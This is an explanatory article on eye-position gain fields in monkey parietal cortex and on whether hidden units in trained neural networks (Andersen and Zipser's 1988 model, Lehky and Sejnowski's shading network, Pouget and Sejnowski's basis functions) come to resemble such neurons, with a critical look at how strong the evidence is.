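# Do trained neural networks form neuron-like units? Gain fields, place cells and language models

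## What is a gain field, and when does a network unit resemble a neuron?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections. Training changes the connections until the network gives the right output for each input. It sets no target for the units between input and output, but researchers have found that some of these units come to respond much like neurons in an animal's brain. They have reported such units in networks that locate objects, navigate or classify images, and some are now looking for similar units in large language models.

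In an early example, Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, described a small network that they had trained to work out where an object lies relative to the head. The posterior parietal cortex is a region towards the top and back of the brain that helps to guide movement by sight. The network's internal units came to resemble neurons that Andersen and his colleagues had recorded there in monkeys. They shared a pattern called a gain field, in which the direction of gaze scales a neuron's response to a visual stimulus without changing which part of the retina the neuron responds to. Zipser wrote that he had not expected the resemblance, and that the units could account for the properties of about half the neurons in the area.

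### The problem of the moving eye

A cup on a table casts its image on some spot of the retina. When the eyes turn towards the window, the cup's image lands on a different spot, and another object's image may fall where the cup's was. The image's position on the retina is therefore not enough to determine where the hand should go. Yet people reach accurately wherever their eyes point, even when they cannot see their hand moving. Andersen and Zipser also note that if you press on an eyeball so that the eye moves passively, the world appears to jump, but if you move your eyes voluntarily and the image shifts in the same way, the world looks still. Some signal about eye position must be correcting for the voluntary movement.

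Two ways of measuring location are in play. Retinotopic coordinates give a location relative to the retina, and so relative to the point of gaze. Head-centred coordinates (the older papers write "craniotopic") give it relative to the head. As long as the head stays still, the one follows from the other by addition:

head-centred location = retinal location + eye position

If the eyes point 20° to the left and an object appears 10° to the right of the centre of gaze, the object lies 10° to the left of straight ahead. The sum is easy on paper, but it is much less obvious how a population of neurons computes it.

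The effects of damage to the posterior parietal cortex suggest that this region helps link sight to movement. Patients with such damage misreach for things they can see, often despite having normal visual fields. Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues (1990), in *Eye Position Effects on Visual, Memory, and Saccade-Related Activity*, note that the damage also impairs saccades, the quick jumps of the eye from one target to another, when they are made to visual targets, but not when they are made to sounds, to touch or on spoken command.

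To find out which coordinates a neuron uses, researchers map its receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. A plot of the firing rate against one variable, such as the horizontal position of the stimulus, is a tuning curve, which usually peaks at the neuron's preferred location. Andersen and Zipser reasoned that a receptive field is retinotopic if it moves with the eyes, but must be at least head-centred if it stays in the same place in the room while the eyes move.

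### What the recordings from area 7a showed

The neurons they recorded lie in area 7a, a subdivision of the monkey's posterior parietal cortex. Andersen and Mountcastle (1983), in *The Influence of the Angle of Gaze upon the Excitability*, had already studied how gaze direction affects neurons there. Their monkeys sat with the head fixed, held their gaze on a small light and released a key when it dimmed. A test square flashed at a constant distance and direction from the light, so that it always struck the same part of the retina. Of 72 neurons, 44 (61%) responded differently when the monkey looked in a different direction. Over the steepest 20° of gaze shift, the response at the better eye position was typically 3.8 times the response at the worse one. The effect depended on attention, since they rarely saw it when the animal was awake but had no task.

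The later experiment mapped the effect more fully by having the monkey fixate each of nine points on a three-by-three grid, spaced 20° apart. The stimulus always appeared at the most responsive spot of the neuron's receptive field. One neuron, whose receptive field was below and to the right of the point of gaze, fired strongly when the monkey looked up and left, less when it looked straight ahead, and not at all when it looked down and right, although the retinal stimulus was the same each time. Andersen and Zipser call the map of nine responses a spatial gain field. Chang, Papadimitriou and Snyder (2009), in *Using a Compound Gain Field to Compute a Reach Plan*, define the term more broadly as the scaling of a tuned response by a signal about posture, which can be the position of the hand as well as the eye.

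Nine responses to one retinal spot cannot alone show that the receptive field stays fixed on the retina, because a field that shifted across the retina as the eyes turned would also change the response at that spot. The experimenters therefore moved the stimulus along a line through the receptive field and repeated the sweep at different eye positions. The tuning curves grew and shrank, but the locations of their peaks and their symmetry did not change.

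The background could also have altered the response, because everything else in the room shifts on the retina when the eyes turn. Many of the recordings took place in darkness, with only the stimulus and the fixation point visible. The researchers also tested 12 neurons in a lighted room while the monkey looked through prisms that made its eyes turn left or right but kept the image of the room at the same place on the retina. Gaze still affected the response in 11 of them.

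### A product of two terms

Andersen and Zipser summarised the behaviour in one equation:

A = G(eₓ, eᵧ) × W(rₓ, rᵧ)

Here A is the firing rate, W is the response profile across horizontal and vertical retinal position, and G is a gain factor that depends on horizontal and vertical eye position. An invented example uses only the horizontal direction. With the eyes straight ahead, the neuron fires 30 spikes per second to a stimulus 10° right of the centre of gaze, and 20 spikes per second to a stimulus at the centre or 20° right of it. Its gain is 1.5 when the eyes point 20° left, 1 when they point straight ahead and 0.5 when they point 20° right.

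| Eye position | Gain | Stimulus at 0° on the retina | Stimulus 10° right | Stimulus 20° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 1.5 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Straight ahead | 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 20° right | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The peak is at 10° in every row, so the receptive field is retinotopic. But a rate of 30 spikes per second occurs three times in the table, and adding eye position to retinal position gives three different places relative to the head: 20° left, straight ahead and 10° right. This neuron's firing rate alone therefore cannot distinguish them. Suppose a neighbour has the same receptive field and the opposite gain, 0.5 on the left and 1.5 on the right. It fires 10, 10 and 30 spikes per second in those three cases, which distinguishes the place 10° to the right from the other two. A third neuron, with its receptive field centred at 20°, would separate the remaining two. Together,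 the neurons' firing rates identify the location relative to the head, although no single neuron has a fixed preferred place relative to the head.

That was the situation Andersen and Zipser believed they had found. Some of their neurons did respond best to one head-centred location, but only while the monkey looked in a suitable direction, and they never found a neuron whose preference held at all eye positions. (Decades later Yang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributions of Visual Receptive Fields from Retinotopic to Craniotopic Coordinates*, described a spread from retinotopic to head-centred fields in a neighbouring parietal area and in the frontal eye fields.)

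### How many gain fields are planar?

The invented neuron's gain changes by the same amount for each degree the gaze shifts. In two dimensions, such a gain field is a tilted plane. Andersen and Zipser tested for this by fitting the responses with a linear model, with a constant and one slope each for horizontal and vertical eye position. For each fit, they checked whether the plane explained a significant part of the variation and whether the data departed significantly from the plane.

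They had complete maps for 87 neurons and excluded 16 that showed no gain field. Of the remaining 71, 39% were planar, with a significant slope and no significant misfit. Another 38% had both a significant slope and a significant misfit, usually because one of the nine responses formed a bump. The last 23% had no planar component, and most of these had peaked gain fields, with the strongest response at one eye position.

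A noisy neuron passes a test for departures from a plane more easily than a reliable one, so "planar" in these proportions means only that the test detected no departure within 20° either side of straight ahead. Andersen and Zipser also give a looser figure, 55% "planar or largely planar", which seems to include the bumpy gain fields that looked flat enough by eye. The evidence that gain fields exist at all is stronger. In the 1990 study, Andersen and colleagues ran the same kind of analysis on 100 sets of random numbers and found no gain field in 93, a non-planar one in 5 and a planar one in 2.

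All the percentages so far, apart from that random control, refer to evoked activity, which is the firing during and just after the stimulus minus the background firing before it. The share of neurons with planar or largely planar gain fields rose from 55% to 78% when Andersen and Zipser analysed the same neurons' total activity, which includes the background. They thought total activity was the more likely signal for locating things, since it is what a neuron sends to other neurons.

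The argument is reasonable, but the two measures describe different things. Imagine a neuron whose background rises from 5 to 10 to 15 spikes per second as the eyes move rightward, while the stimulus always adds 20. The total rises linearly from 25 to 30 to 35 and would count as a planar gain field, even though gaze only adds to the response and does not scale it. A falling background can also hide a rising evoked response. Among the neurons with planar gain fields for total activity, Andersen and Zipser found that 48% had an evoked response that varied with gaze over a nearly constant background. In 28%, the background and the evoked response changed in parallel, and in 24% they changed in different ways but their sum was still planar.

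The choice also changes how many neurons count as having a gain field. Andersen and colleagues mapped 91 neurons in area 7a and the nearby lateral intraparietal area in 1990. For visual responses, 43 of them had gain fields by the evoked measure and 68 by the total. So whether a network's units match the gain fields of parietal neurons can depend on which measure researchers use for the units and which for the neurons.

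### What training leaves open

The network in the comparison has a simple layered structure: an input layer whose activity the modeller sets, one or more layers of hidden units, and an output layer that gives the answer. Each connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum x through an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The result is always between 0 and 1. It stays near 0 for strongly negative sums, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near 1, somewhat as a neuron has a threshold and a maximum firing rate.

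The weights begin as random numbers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gave a procedure for improving them. The network computes an output from an input, and the error is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and desired outputs. The procedure then uses calculus to find how each weight affects the error. It can calculate this directly for weights that feed an output unit. A hidden unit affects the error only through the units it feeds, so the procedure works backwards from the output. It multiplies the error signal of each of those units by the connecting weight and adds the results. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats.

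In one demonstration, they trained a network on facts about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The input named a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and the network had to output the correct relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or age. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right.

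Nobody had specified that a unit should encode generation. Hidden units are free in the sense that the task does not specify what they should do, and the modeller does not make resemblance to real neurons a target. But the modeller still constrains them by choosing the number of units, the S-shaped function and the coding of inputs and outputs. In the family-tree network, Rumelhart and colleagues also made all weights decay slightly during training, to make them easier to interpret. Andersen and Zipser modelled the inputs of their network on signals recorded in area 7a.

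### Three things "neuron-like" can mean

The most modest claim is that single units are tuned like neurons, meaning that a hidden unit's receptive field stays at one place on the retina while eye position changes the size of its response. This is easy to check but not very specific. Chang and colleagues list gain fields for eye position in the primary visual cortex, the premotor cortex and the superior colliculus, among other places, and *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space* calls them widespread and "perhaps even ubiquitous" in the visual areas of the cortex. A unit with a gain field therefore resembles neurons in much of the visual system, and only a more detailed match could tie it to area 7a. The proportions of different gain fields also matter, because a network whose units all had planar gain fields would have no counterpart for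 the neurons with peaked ones.

Andersen and Zipser make a stronger claim, that the units as a group develop "the same distributed coding that is found in the brain". Similarities between single units and neurons do not guarantee this. For example, a hundred units with perfect planar gain fields, all increasing as the eyes move left, would carry no information about whether the eyes point up or down. In the 1990 recordings, the gain fields sloped in all directions across the population. To support the stronger claim, a comparison has to include the spread of slopes and receptive fields, and what can be read out from all the units together.

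The strongest claim is that the network and the brain perform the same computation. Andersen and Zipser meant that the two follow the same steps. The likeness suggested to them that the brain uses "the same computational algorithm" that back-propagation had found. By 1990 Andersen and colleagues wrote only that the model "may employ an algorithm similar to that used by the brain". The claim does not require the brain to learn by back-propagation, which Rumelhart and colleagues themselves considered implausible in its existing form. But it does require more than matching responses, because two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different steps. For example, the equation A = G × W describes a neuron's firing rate but doesn't show whether the neuron multiplies two signals or adds them and passes the sum through a curved function. The network's output units also give the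 head-centred location at every eye position, and Andersen and Zipser had found no neurons in area 7a that do this. They suggested that such neurons might be in another area, or that no single neuron does this job and the location becomes explicit only when the eye or the finger points at the target.

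## What did the 1988 network of the parietal cortex learn?

In January 1987 Zipser was studying back-propagation, not trying to model the brain. He tried to train a network to add two vectors, as the conversion to head-centred location requires. A network can do this quite accurately without a hidden layer, but Zipser included one, and its units unexpectedly resembled neurons in area 7a. The two men published the network in *Nature* in 1988 and described it at greater length in their companion paper on coordinate transformations. The *Nature* paper's title limits the match to "a subset of posterior parietal neurons".

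### The inputs and the targets

The network had 104 input units, 100 of which formed a ten-by-ten model retina. Each retinal unit responded most strongly to a spot of light at its own position, and its response fell off with distance along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Neighbouring curves were centred 8° apart and overlapped, so a single spot activated a patch of units. Zipser and Andersen modelled these units on the neurons in area 7a that respond to light but not to eye position.

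The other four inputs gave eye position, two for horizontal and two for vertical. Within each pair, one unit became more active as the eyes moved in a given direction and the other became less active. Andersen and Zipser also based these units on recordings, fitting straight lines to the firing rates of 30 neurons that responded to eye position alone. The sum of the 30 lines curved upwards, so in later simulations they replaced the straight line with a squared function, which gave indistinguishable results.

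In the simulations that Andersen and Zipser illustrate, the hidden layer had nine units, each connected to all the inputs, with 900 connections from the retina and 36 from the four eye-position units. Andersen and Zipser compared this imbalance to the anatomy of the brain, where the nuclei thought to relay eye position to the parietal cortex are small compared with the visual areas that feed it. But they chose the number of eye-position units themselves, so the model shows that four are enough, not that the brain needs so few.

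They tried two codes for the output layer. In the monotonic code, each output unit's activity rose or fell steadily with the object's horizontal or vertical position relative to the head. In the Gaussian code, each output unit had a preferred place relative to the head and responded less to objects further from it, as the retinal units did for places on the retina.

Back-propagation needs a "teacher", a source of correct answers, and the modellers wanted one that an animal could plausibly have. Suppose an object lies 10° to the left of straight ahead. If the animal looks directly at it, its eyes will also point 10° left, wherever they pointed before. The neurons that signal eye position would then supply the correct answer in the monotonic code. *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* (Zipser, 1989) describes a different source for the Gaussian code, the place where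 the object's image would fall on the retina if the eyes pointed straight ahead.

### A thousand trials

Each training trial began with a random retinal position and a random eye position. The computer added them to get the correct location, ran the inputs through the network and compared the actual outputs with the correct ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one output unit's activity should rise evenly from 0 for an object 60° left to 1 for an object 60° right. For the earlier object, 10° to the left, the correct activity is about 0.42. If the untrained network gives 0.60, which corresponds to 12° right, it is wrong by 22°. Back-propagation then adjusted the weights, and the next trial used a new pair of positions.

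Within about 1,000 trials the error had fallen below 8°, the distance between neighbouring centres on the model retina. The network can locate a spot more precisely than this spacing because the retinal units overlap. A spot halfway between two centres activates both units equally, and the network can use the ratio of their activities. Andersen and Zipser report that with longer training the error always settled to a very low value.

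### What the hidden units did

They then examined the hidden units much as Andersen had examined neurons. They set the eye-position inputs to each of nine positions, spaced 20° apart, and mapped every unit's response to a spot across 80° of the visual field. The receptive fields stayed at the same place on the model retina at all nine eye positions, but the size of the response changed, so the units had gain fields. These gain fields were roughly planar.

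The units' receptive fields were also large and often oddly shaped, like those of neurons in area 7a. Andersen and Zipser sorted the fields of units and neurons into three classes: a single smooth peak, one main peak with some smaller ones, and several main peaks. They measured each neuron's firing at 17 places on the retina and drew a smooth surface through the results, then plotted the units' fields in the same way. The examples look alike, but Andersen and Zipser call the comparison qualitative, and the smoothing may have removed fine differences between the two sets.

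Training does little to explain the resemblance between model units and neurons in the most complex class. Three of the most complex model fields that Zipser shows belong to untrained units with random weights, while the trained units in the same figure had received 1,000 trials. Training smoothed the fields and produced a single peak, usually moving it towards the edge of the visual field. As a result, trained units seldom resembled the most complex neurons, and an untrained network matched those neurons better.

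### Background and evoked activity

The hidden units also showed all three relations between background and evoked activity that Andersen and Zipser had found in neurons whose total activity had a planar gain field. The most common pattern in a simulation depended on which output code the modellers chose and on whether they let training adjust each unit's bias (the constant added to its input) or held it fixed.

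| Network | Typical pattern in the hidden units | Share of these area 7a neurons with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic code, trained biases | Background and evoked response change in parallel | 28% |
| Monotonic code, fixed biases | Evoked response changes, background changes little | 48% |
| Gaussian code | The two change in unrelated ways, but their sum is planar | 24% |

Andersen and Zipser traced much of this variety to the S-shaped function of the hidden units. Fixed biases produced the pattern that was most common among the neurons, so they suggested that about half the neurons receive inhibition from their neighbours and that learning does not adjust this inhibition. The Gaussian code produced the unrelated pattern much more often than the monotonic code did, so they raised the possibility that the parietal cortex serves both kinds of output.

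Both conclusions are reasonable guesses, but they come from fitting the model to the data. The modellers had three patterns to explain and produced them mainly with three versions of the network. They do not describe a single network that produces all three in the recorded proportions. A reader could therefore accept that networks of this type can produce each pattern and still doubt that the model explains why area 7a has this particular mixture.

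### How close was the match?

Zipser's 1989 account puts numbers on the comparison of gain fields:

| Share of gain fields | Monotonic code | Gaussian code | Neurons in area 7a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total activity: planar | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Evoked activity: planar or monotonic | 78% | 36% | 55% |

He calls the similarity striking. For total activity, the model matches most of the neurons, but it is too uniform, because every hidden unit had a planar gain field and only four in five neurons did.

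The evoked responses are harder to interpret because they depended heavily on the output code. Switching from the monotonic to the Gaussian code cut the share of planar or monotonic gain fields from 78% to 36%, a drop about twice the distance between either network and the neurons' 55%. If the cortex serves both kinds of output, the neurons might be a mixture, and a population with 45% of its units from the monotonic network and 55% from the Gaussian one would match their figure. But some mixture would match any figure between 36% and 78%, so this agreement is weak evidence. A mixture also cannot explain the total-activity figure, which was 100% in both networks and 80% in the neurons.

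Zipser does not say how many units or training runs the percentages are based on. In a network with nine hidden units, each unit accounts for about 11 percentage points. He also does not say what counted as planar for a hidden unit. The test for neurons compared departures from a plane with the variation between repeated trials, but a hidden unit always gives the same response to the same input, so it has no such variation. The most important omission is that he gives no percentages for untrained units. If random weights produced planar gain fields nearly as often, his table would be weaker evidence that the network learned them.

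The model failed most clearly on peaked gain fields. Andersen and Zipser reported them in 22% of the neurons but found none in the model. (The 22% probably refers to total activity, since 78% of neurons had planar or largely planar gain fields by that measure. By the evoked measure, the Gaussian network had many gain fields that were not planar.) They suggested that the neurons with peaked gain fields may not take part in the coordinate transformation. That could be true, but they offered no independent evidence for it, and almost any model could be defended by saying that the neurons it fails to match do something else.

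### What the modellers claimed about the brain

Andersen and Zipser suggested that area 7a and the network use the same algorithm, but they did not present the network as a literal model of the cortex. They described network models in general as "very far removed from the structure of actual brains". They wanted to know whether the likeness was a fundamental outcome of doing coordinate transformations in parallel networks or was more accidental.

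To find out, they proposed making the model more realistic. It could use Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together, and separate pathways to carry the error backwards. If the same code still appeared, it would deserve more attention. They also proposed modelling neurons in the visual area V4, which respond more strongly to particular combinations of a cue and a test pattern when a monkey has to match the two. One could train a network on the matching task and see whether its hidden units came to resemble those neurons. This would test the method more fairly than area 7a did, because the modellers would commit to a task before they knew what the units would look like.

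Zipser and Andersen also had reasons, independent of their network, for thinking that the parietal cortex learns its coordinate transformation. An animal's body changes size as it grows, so fixing the connections in advance would be impractical. Adults also recalibrate quickly when they look through prisms that distort space, which suggests that the connections stay adjustable throughout life. Neither argument is evidence for a particular learning procedure in the brain.

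Zipser wrote that his observations "do not imply that back propagation is actually used in the brain", though they raise the possibility of some analogous procedure. He considered it an empirical question whether the cortex has such a mechanism. Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, was more doubtful. In the same year he called it "unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation", as Quanta Magazine (2021) recounts. Even if Crick was right, the network could still resemble the cortex, because different learning procedures can lead to similar weights. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan later obtained similar behaviour with a form of reinforcement learning, which they described in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*.

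### A network trained on shading

A parallel result from the same year concerned the primary visual cortex, where many neurons respond best to a bar or an edge at a particular angle. Neuroscientists commonly believed that these neurons detect the outlines of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network on a different problem, working out the curvature of a surface from its gradual shading. The network's units developed receptive fields "surprisingly similar" to those of the cortical neurons.

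Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, had already described the set-up in course notes. They used 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces that varied in curvature, orientation, position and lighting direction, and they deliberately left out sharp boundaries. The 122 input units imitated cells that compare the brightness at a point with that around it. These units fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 output units that coded how strongly the surface curved and in which direction. After about 40,000 presentations, the correlation between the outputs and the correct values averaged 0.9. Most of the hidden units had oriented receptive fields, and similar ones appeared each time training restarted from new random weights.

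To find out what each hidden unit contributed, Sejnowski and Lehky looked at its weights to the output layer, which they call the unit's projective field. Some units mainly affected the outputs for the direction of greatest curvature. Others separated convex surfaces from concave ones, and a few, with circular receptive fields, helped to distinguish the larger curvature from the smaller. The receptive fields alone did not reveal these roles, and an experimenter might have concluded from them that most of the units were edge detectors.

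Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network makes the parietal result harder to interpret. Andersen and Zipser took the match between hidden units and neurons as evidence that area 7a computes head-centred location. Lehky and Sejnowski used a similar match to question the accepted function of neurons in the visual cortex. Their network developed apparent edge detectors while learning about shading, so perhaps a network can develop gain fields while learning a task other than locating objects relative to the head. If so, the resemblance alone would not show which task the neurons perform.

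In a similar case from his own report, Zipser trained a network with two hidden units to copy a round spot from its input layer to an identical output layer. The two units came to encode the spot's position along perpendicular axes. He then presented a bar at 25 angles. Both units were strongly tuned to its orientation, with preferred angles 90° apart, although the network had been trained only on round spots.

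Another of Zipser's networks had two simple retinas and had to copy the images on both. When the two images were closely related, as they are when both eyes look at the same point, every hidden unit combined signals from both eyes. When he made the relation between the images random, each unit came to respond to only one eye. Zipser compared this to the loss of binocular neurons in animals whose eyes cannot converge properly. This likeness is more informative than a matching receptive field, because the units and the neurons also changed in the same way when their input changed.

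## Why would training produce gain fields?

The hidden units in the 1988 network had gain fields even though no unit multiplied its inputs. Each unit summed its inputs and applied an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the total. With or without training, this curve can make the response to a stimulus grow or shrink with eye position. To tell whether training produces gain fields, we therefore have to separate the curve's own effect from what the task requires.

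### How a sum can look like a product

In a hypothetical unit, a stimulus at the best retinal location adds 2 to the input, and eye position adds 0 when the eyes point left and 1 when they point right. The unit's bias determines which part of its activation curve it works on.

| Bias | Background, eyes left → right | With stimulus | Evoked response (the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 → 0.018 | 0.047 → 0.119 | 0.041 → 0.101 |
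| −1.5 | 0.182 → 0.378 | 0.622 → 0.818 | 0.440 → 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.731 → 0.881 | 0.953 → 0.982 | 0.222 → 0.101 |

With a bias of −5, the same stimulus evokes about 2.5 times as much activity when the eyes point right. The low end of the sigmoid is almost exponential, and exponentials turn sums into products, since eˢ⁺ᵍ = eˢ × eᵍ. On a true exponential, an extra eye input of 1 would multiply every response by 2.72. A weaker stimulus that adds only 1 to the unit's input evokes activity of 0.011 with the eyes left and 0.029 with the eyes right, a factor of 2.6. The whole receptive field therefore scales by nearly the same factor, as the neurons' tuning curves did.

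With a bias of −1.5, the unit works around the middle of the curve, where the curve is nearly straight. Eye position raises the background and the total by the same amount, so the evoked response doesn't change. With a bias of 1, the unit is near its maximum. Turning the eyes right raises the background, so the stimulus can add less and the evoked response falls by half.

Andersen and Zipser used these three ranges of the curve to explain why the background and evoked response of their hidden units could rise together, why the background could change alone, and why the two could move in opposite directions. The most common pattern among the neurons, an evoked response that varies over a nearly constant background, also fits the low end of the curve, since at a bias of −5 the background is too small for a change in it to be noticeable. At −3 the background rises visibly, from 0.05 to 0.12,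 while the evoked response goes from 0.22 to 0.38.

The same arithmetic explains why the receptive fields stayed at one place on the retina. Eye position adds the same amount to a unit's input wherever the stimulus falls, and the sigmoid's output always rises with its input. So the retinal location that produces the largest response at one eye position does so at every eye position. This is true for any weights, so the network did not have to learn it.

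The wiring also limits the shape of the gain field. If the eye-position inputs are straight-line functions, as in the earlier simulations, a unit's total activity can only rise steadily in one direction of gaze or stay flat, so it cannot peak at a central eye position. The absence of peaked gain fields may therefore be due more to the choice of inputs than to the task. The squared inputs of the later simulations could in principle produce a peak if a unit gave negative weights to both members of an opposed pair, but Andersen and Zipser found no difference in the results.

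### Which targets need more than a sum?

With the monotonic output code, the network only has to add the retinal position and the eye position. A weighted sum of the retinal units can approximate the retinal position, and the eye-position units provide the eye position, so a network can do this without a hidden layer. The task therefore cannot have required gain fields, but the networks trained on it still had them.

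Suppose instead that an output unit uses the Gaussian code, so that it should respond most to objects straight ahead of the head, with a bell-shaped fall-off whose standard deviation is 18°. The table gives the activity the unit should have for four combinations of retinal and eye position, which are enough to show the difficulty.

| | Eyes 20° left | Eyes 20° right |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 20° left on the retina | 0.085 (object 40° left) | 1 (straight ahead) |
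| Stimulus 20° right on the retina | 1 (straight ahead) | 0.085 (object 40° right) |

No function of retinal position, F, added to a function of eye position, G, can produce these four values. The two entries that should be 1 would add up to F for left, F for right, G for left and G for right, and so would the two entries that should be 0.085. The two totals would therefore be equal, but the first should be 2 and the second 0.17. The closest such sum, by squared error, is 0.54 in all four cases, so the animal could not use it to work out where the object is.

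Passing the sum through the output unit's own sigmoid doesn't help. Because the sigmoid always rises, it can separate the two pairs only if F + G is above some level for both members of one pair and below it for both members of the other. That is impossible because F + G adds up to the same total over each pair. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, which a network without a hidden layer cannot solve.

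A hidden layer is enough only if at least some of its units receive both signals and respond nonlinearly to the combination. If the hidden units are linear, the output is still a sum of the original inputs. If each unit receives only retinal or only eye-position signals, the output unit again receives F + G, however nonlinear each unit's response is.

This argument does not require bell-shaped receptive fields with a gain. Two sigmoid units could handle the four cases if each received retinal position plus eye position as its input. Suppose one unit reaches half its maximum when the object is 20° left of straight ahead, and the other when it is 20° right. If their curves are fairly steep, the first unit's activity minus the second's is 0.96 for an object straight ahead and 0.02 for an object 40° to either side. Both units respond most at the edge of the retina at every eye position, but the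 region of the retina where their response rises shifts as the eyes turn. An experimenter who tested them at a single retinal spot would therefore still record a gain field. The 1988 network may have moved towards this kind of solution, since training usually shifted its receptive-field peaks towards the edge of the visual field.

### Gain fields as basis functions

Why, then, would a brain use units that look like a receptive field multiplied by a gain? Pouget and Sejnowski (1997), in *Spatial Transformations in the Parietal Cortex Using Basis Functions*, proposed that such units are useful for many tasks at once. Basis functions are a fixed set of nonlinear responses from which weighted sums can build many other functions. Sines and cosines are a familiar example. In their model, each parietal neuron responds to a product of a Gaussian function of retinal position r and a sigmoid function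 of eye position e:

hᵢ = exp(−(r − rᵢ)² / 2σ²) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(e − eᵢ) / T))

Here rᵢ is the unit's preferred retinal position and σ is the width of its receptive field. The gain reaches half its maximum at eye position eᵢ, and T sets how gradually it rises. An output unit multiplies each response by a separate weight and adds the results.

One way to build a head-centred receptive field from such units starts with two that share a retinal position but have gains that rise at different eye positions. Subtracting one unit's response from the other's leaves a response only when the stimulus is near that retinal position and the eyes are near a particular angle. A receptive field for objects straight ahead comes from adding up these differences for the combinations of retinal position and eye angle that match that direction, such as 20° right on the retina with the eyes 20° left, 0° with 0°,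 and 20° left with the eyes 20° right.

Pouget and Sejnowski tested the idea with 121 units, which covered every combination of 11 retinal centres, spaced 12° apart from −60° to 60°, and 11 eye positions at which responses were half their maximum, spaced 8° apart from −40° to 40°. They adjusted only the weights from the units to the output, using 441 pairs of retinal and eye position. The same units could produce both a head-centred and a retinotopic Gaussian receptive field, to within 3% of the correct values on average. Saying that the units use one of the two coordinate systems would therefore be arbitrary. The head-centred field might be used for reaching and the retinotopic one for eye movements.

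It matters that each unit multiplies a Gaussian of retinal position by a sigmoid of eye position. If it added them, any weighted sum of units would again be F + G, and the argument about the four cases would apply. Pouget and Sejnowski prove the point more generally by finding a function that such sums cannot approximate. Their example, e^(−a²) × sin a with a = r + e, depends only on head-centred location. Its average over either position is zero when the other is held fixed, so it is orthogonal to any function of one variable alone.

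The scheme needs 121 units for horizontal position alone. Eleven steps for each of two retinal and two eye-position directions would need 11⁴ units, or 14,641, and adding two directions of head position would raise the number to about 1.8 million. The 1988 network did its two-dimensional task with nine hidden units. Pouget and Sejnowski explain that it needed fewer because back-propagation specialised its hidden units for one target, while a basis set has to serve targets not chosen in advance. They suggest that the brain could save neurons by covering only the combinations it uses, or by dividing the work among areas that each combine a few signals.

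In return, learning becomes simpler, since only the output weights have to change for a new task. They used the delta rule, which adjusts each weight in proportion to the output error and the activity of its input unit. They add that Salinas and Abbott had shown in 1995 that even simpler rules based on correlated activity could learn these weights. The basis units could form largely without an error signal. On this account, which differs from Andersen and Zipser's, an animal might have gain fields before it has learned to locate anything relative to its head.

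### Are parietal neurons curved enough?

Pouget and Sejnowski considered a linear code as the alternative, in which each neuron's firing rate is proportional to how far an object lies from the head in the neuron's preferred direction. An object's head-centred location is the sum of its retinal position and the eye position, so such a neuron would add a term for each. Its response would rise steadily across the whole visual field, and its preferred direction would be the same for retinal position and eye position.

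The recordings contradict most of this. Parietal receptive fields are usually bell-shaped and average about 44° across, far less than the whole visual field. For each of seven neurons that Andersen's group had mapped fully at several eye positions, a product fitted the responses better than a sum. Evidence on preferred directions was limited. Pouget and Sejnowski found only two neurons with both maps published, and the two directions were opposite in each neuron.

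These facts are evidence against linear neurons, but they don't settle what the area as a whole contributes. In *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, an earlier and shorter version of the argument, Pouget and Sejnowski accepted that later stages might average out the curvature, in which case a linear code would still capture the essence of the computation. They thought this unlikely because areas that receive parietal signals contain neurons with bell-shaped head-centred receptive fields, which a linear code cannot produce.

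The approximately planar gain fields are a problem for the theory that explains them as basis functions. A Gaussian of retinal position multiplied by a linear function of eye position is not a basis function. If the stimulus stays at one retinal spot, any weighted sum of such units changes linearly with eye position, but a head-centred bump has to rise and fall. So if the neurons' gain were planar over the full range of gaze, weighted sums of their responses could not produce the Gaussian target either.

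Pouget and Sejnowski reply that measurements at nine eye positions within 20° of straight ahead cannot distinguish a plane from the middle of a sigmoid. They fitted a plane αeₓ + βeᵧ + γ to the gain field of each of 174 neurons in area 7a, then calculated the shortest distance the eyes would have to turn before the neuron stopped firing, |γ| / √(α² + β²). For example, a neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second with the eyes straight ahead and loses half a spike per second per degree would stop firing at 40°. For many neurons this distance was within 40°, the working range of normal eye movements, so their gain could not be linear over that range. Simulated units whose gain was linear with a floor at zero worked as well as sigmoid ones.

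The result depends on extending the fitted planes beyond the tested positions, as Pouget and Sejnowski acknowledge. It also doesn't cover every neuron, because two large groups would not have reached zero until beyond 80°. Direct measurements at wider eye positions would be better evidence. Pouget and Sejnowski cite recordings by Squatrito and Maioli in which sigmoids best described the area 7a cells that respond to eye position alone. Andersen and Zipser had fitted cells of this kind with straight lines, again within 20°.

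Pouget and Sejnowski also count at least 71% of the neurons with planar total activity as combining the two signals nonlinearly. This is evidence against plain addition, but a sigmoid applied to the sum would also be nonlinear. A true product and the low end of a sigmoid fit the recordings about equally well.

### Gain from connections between neurons

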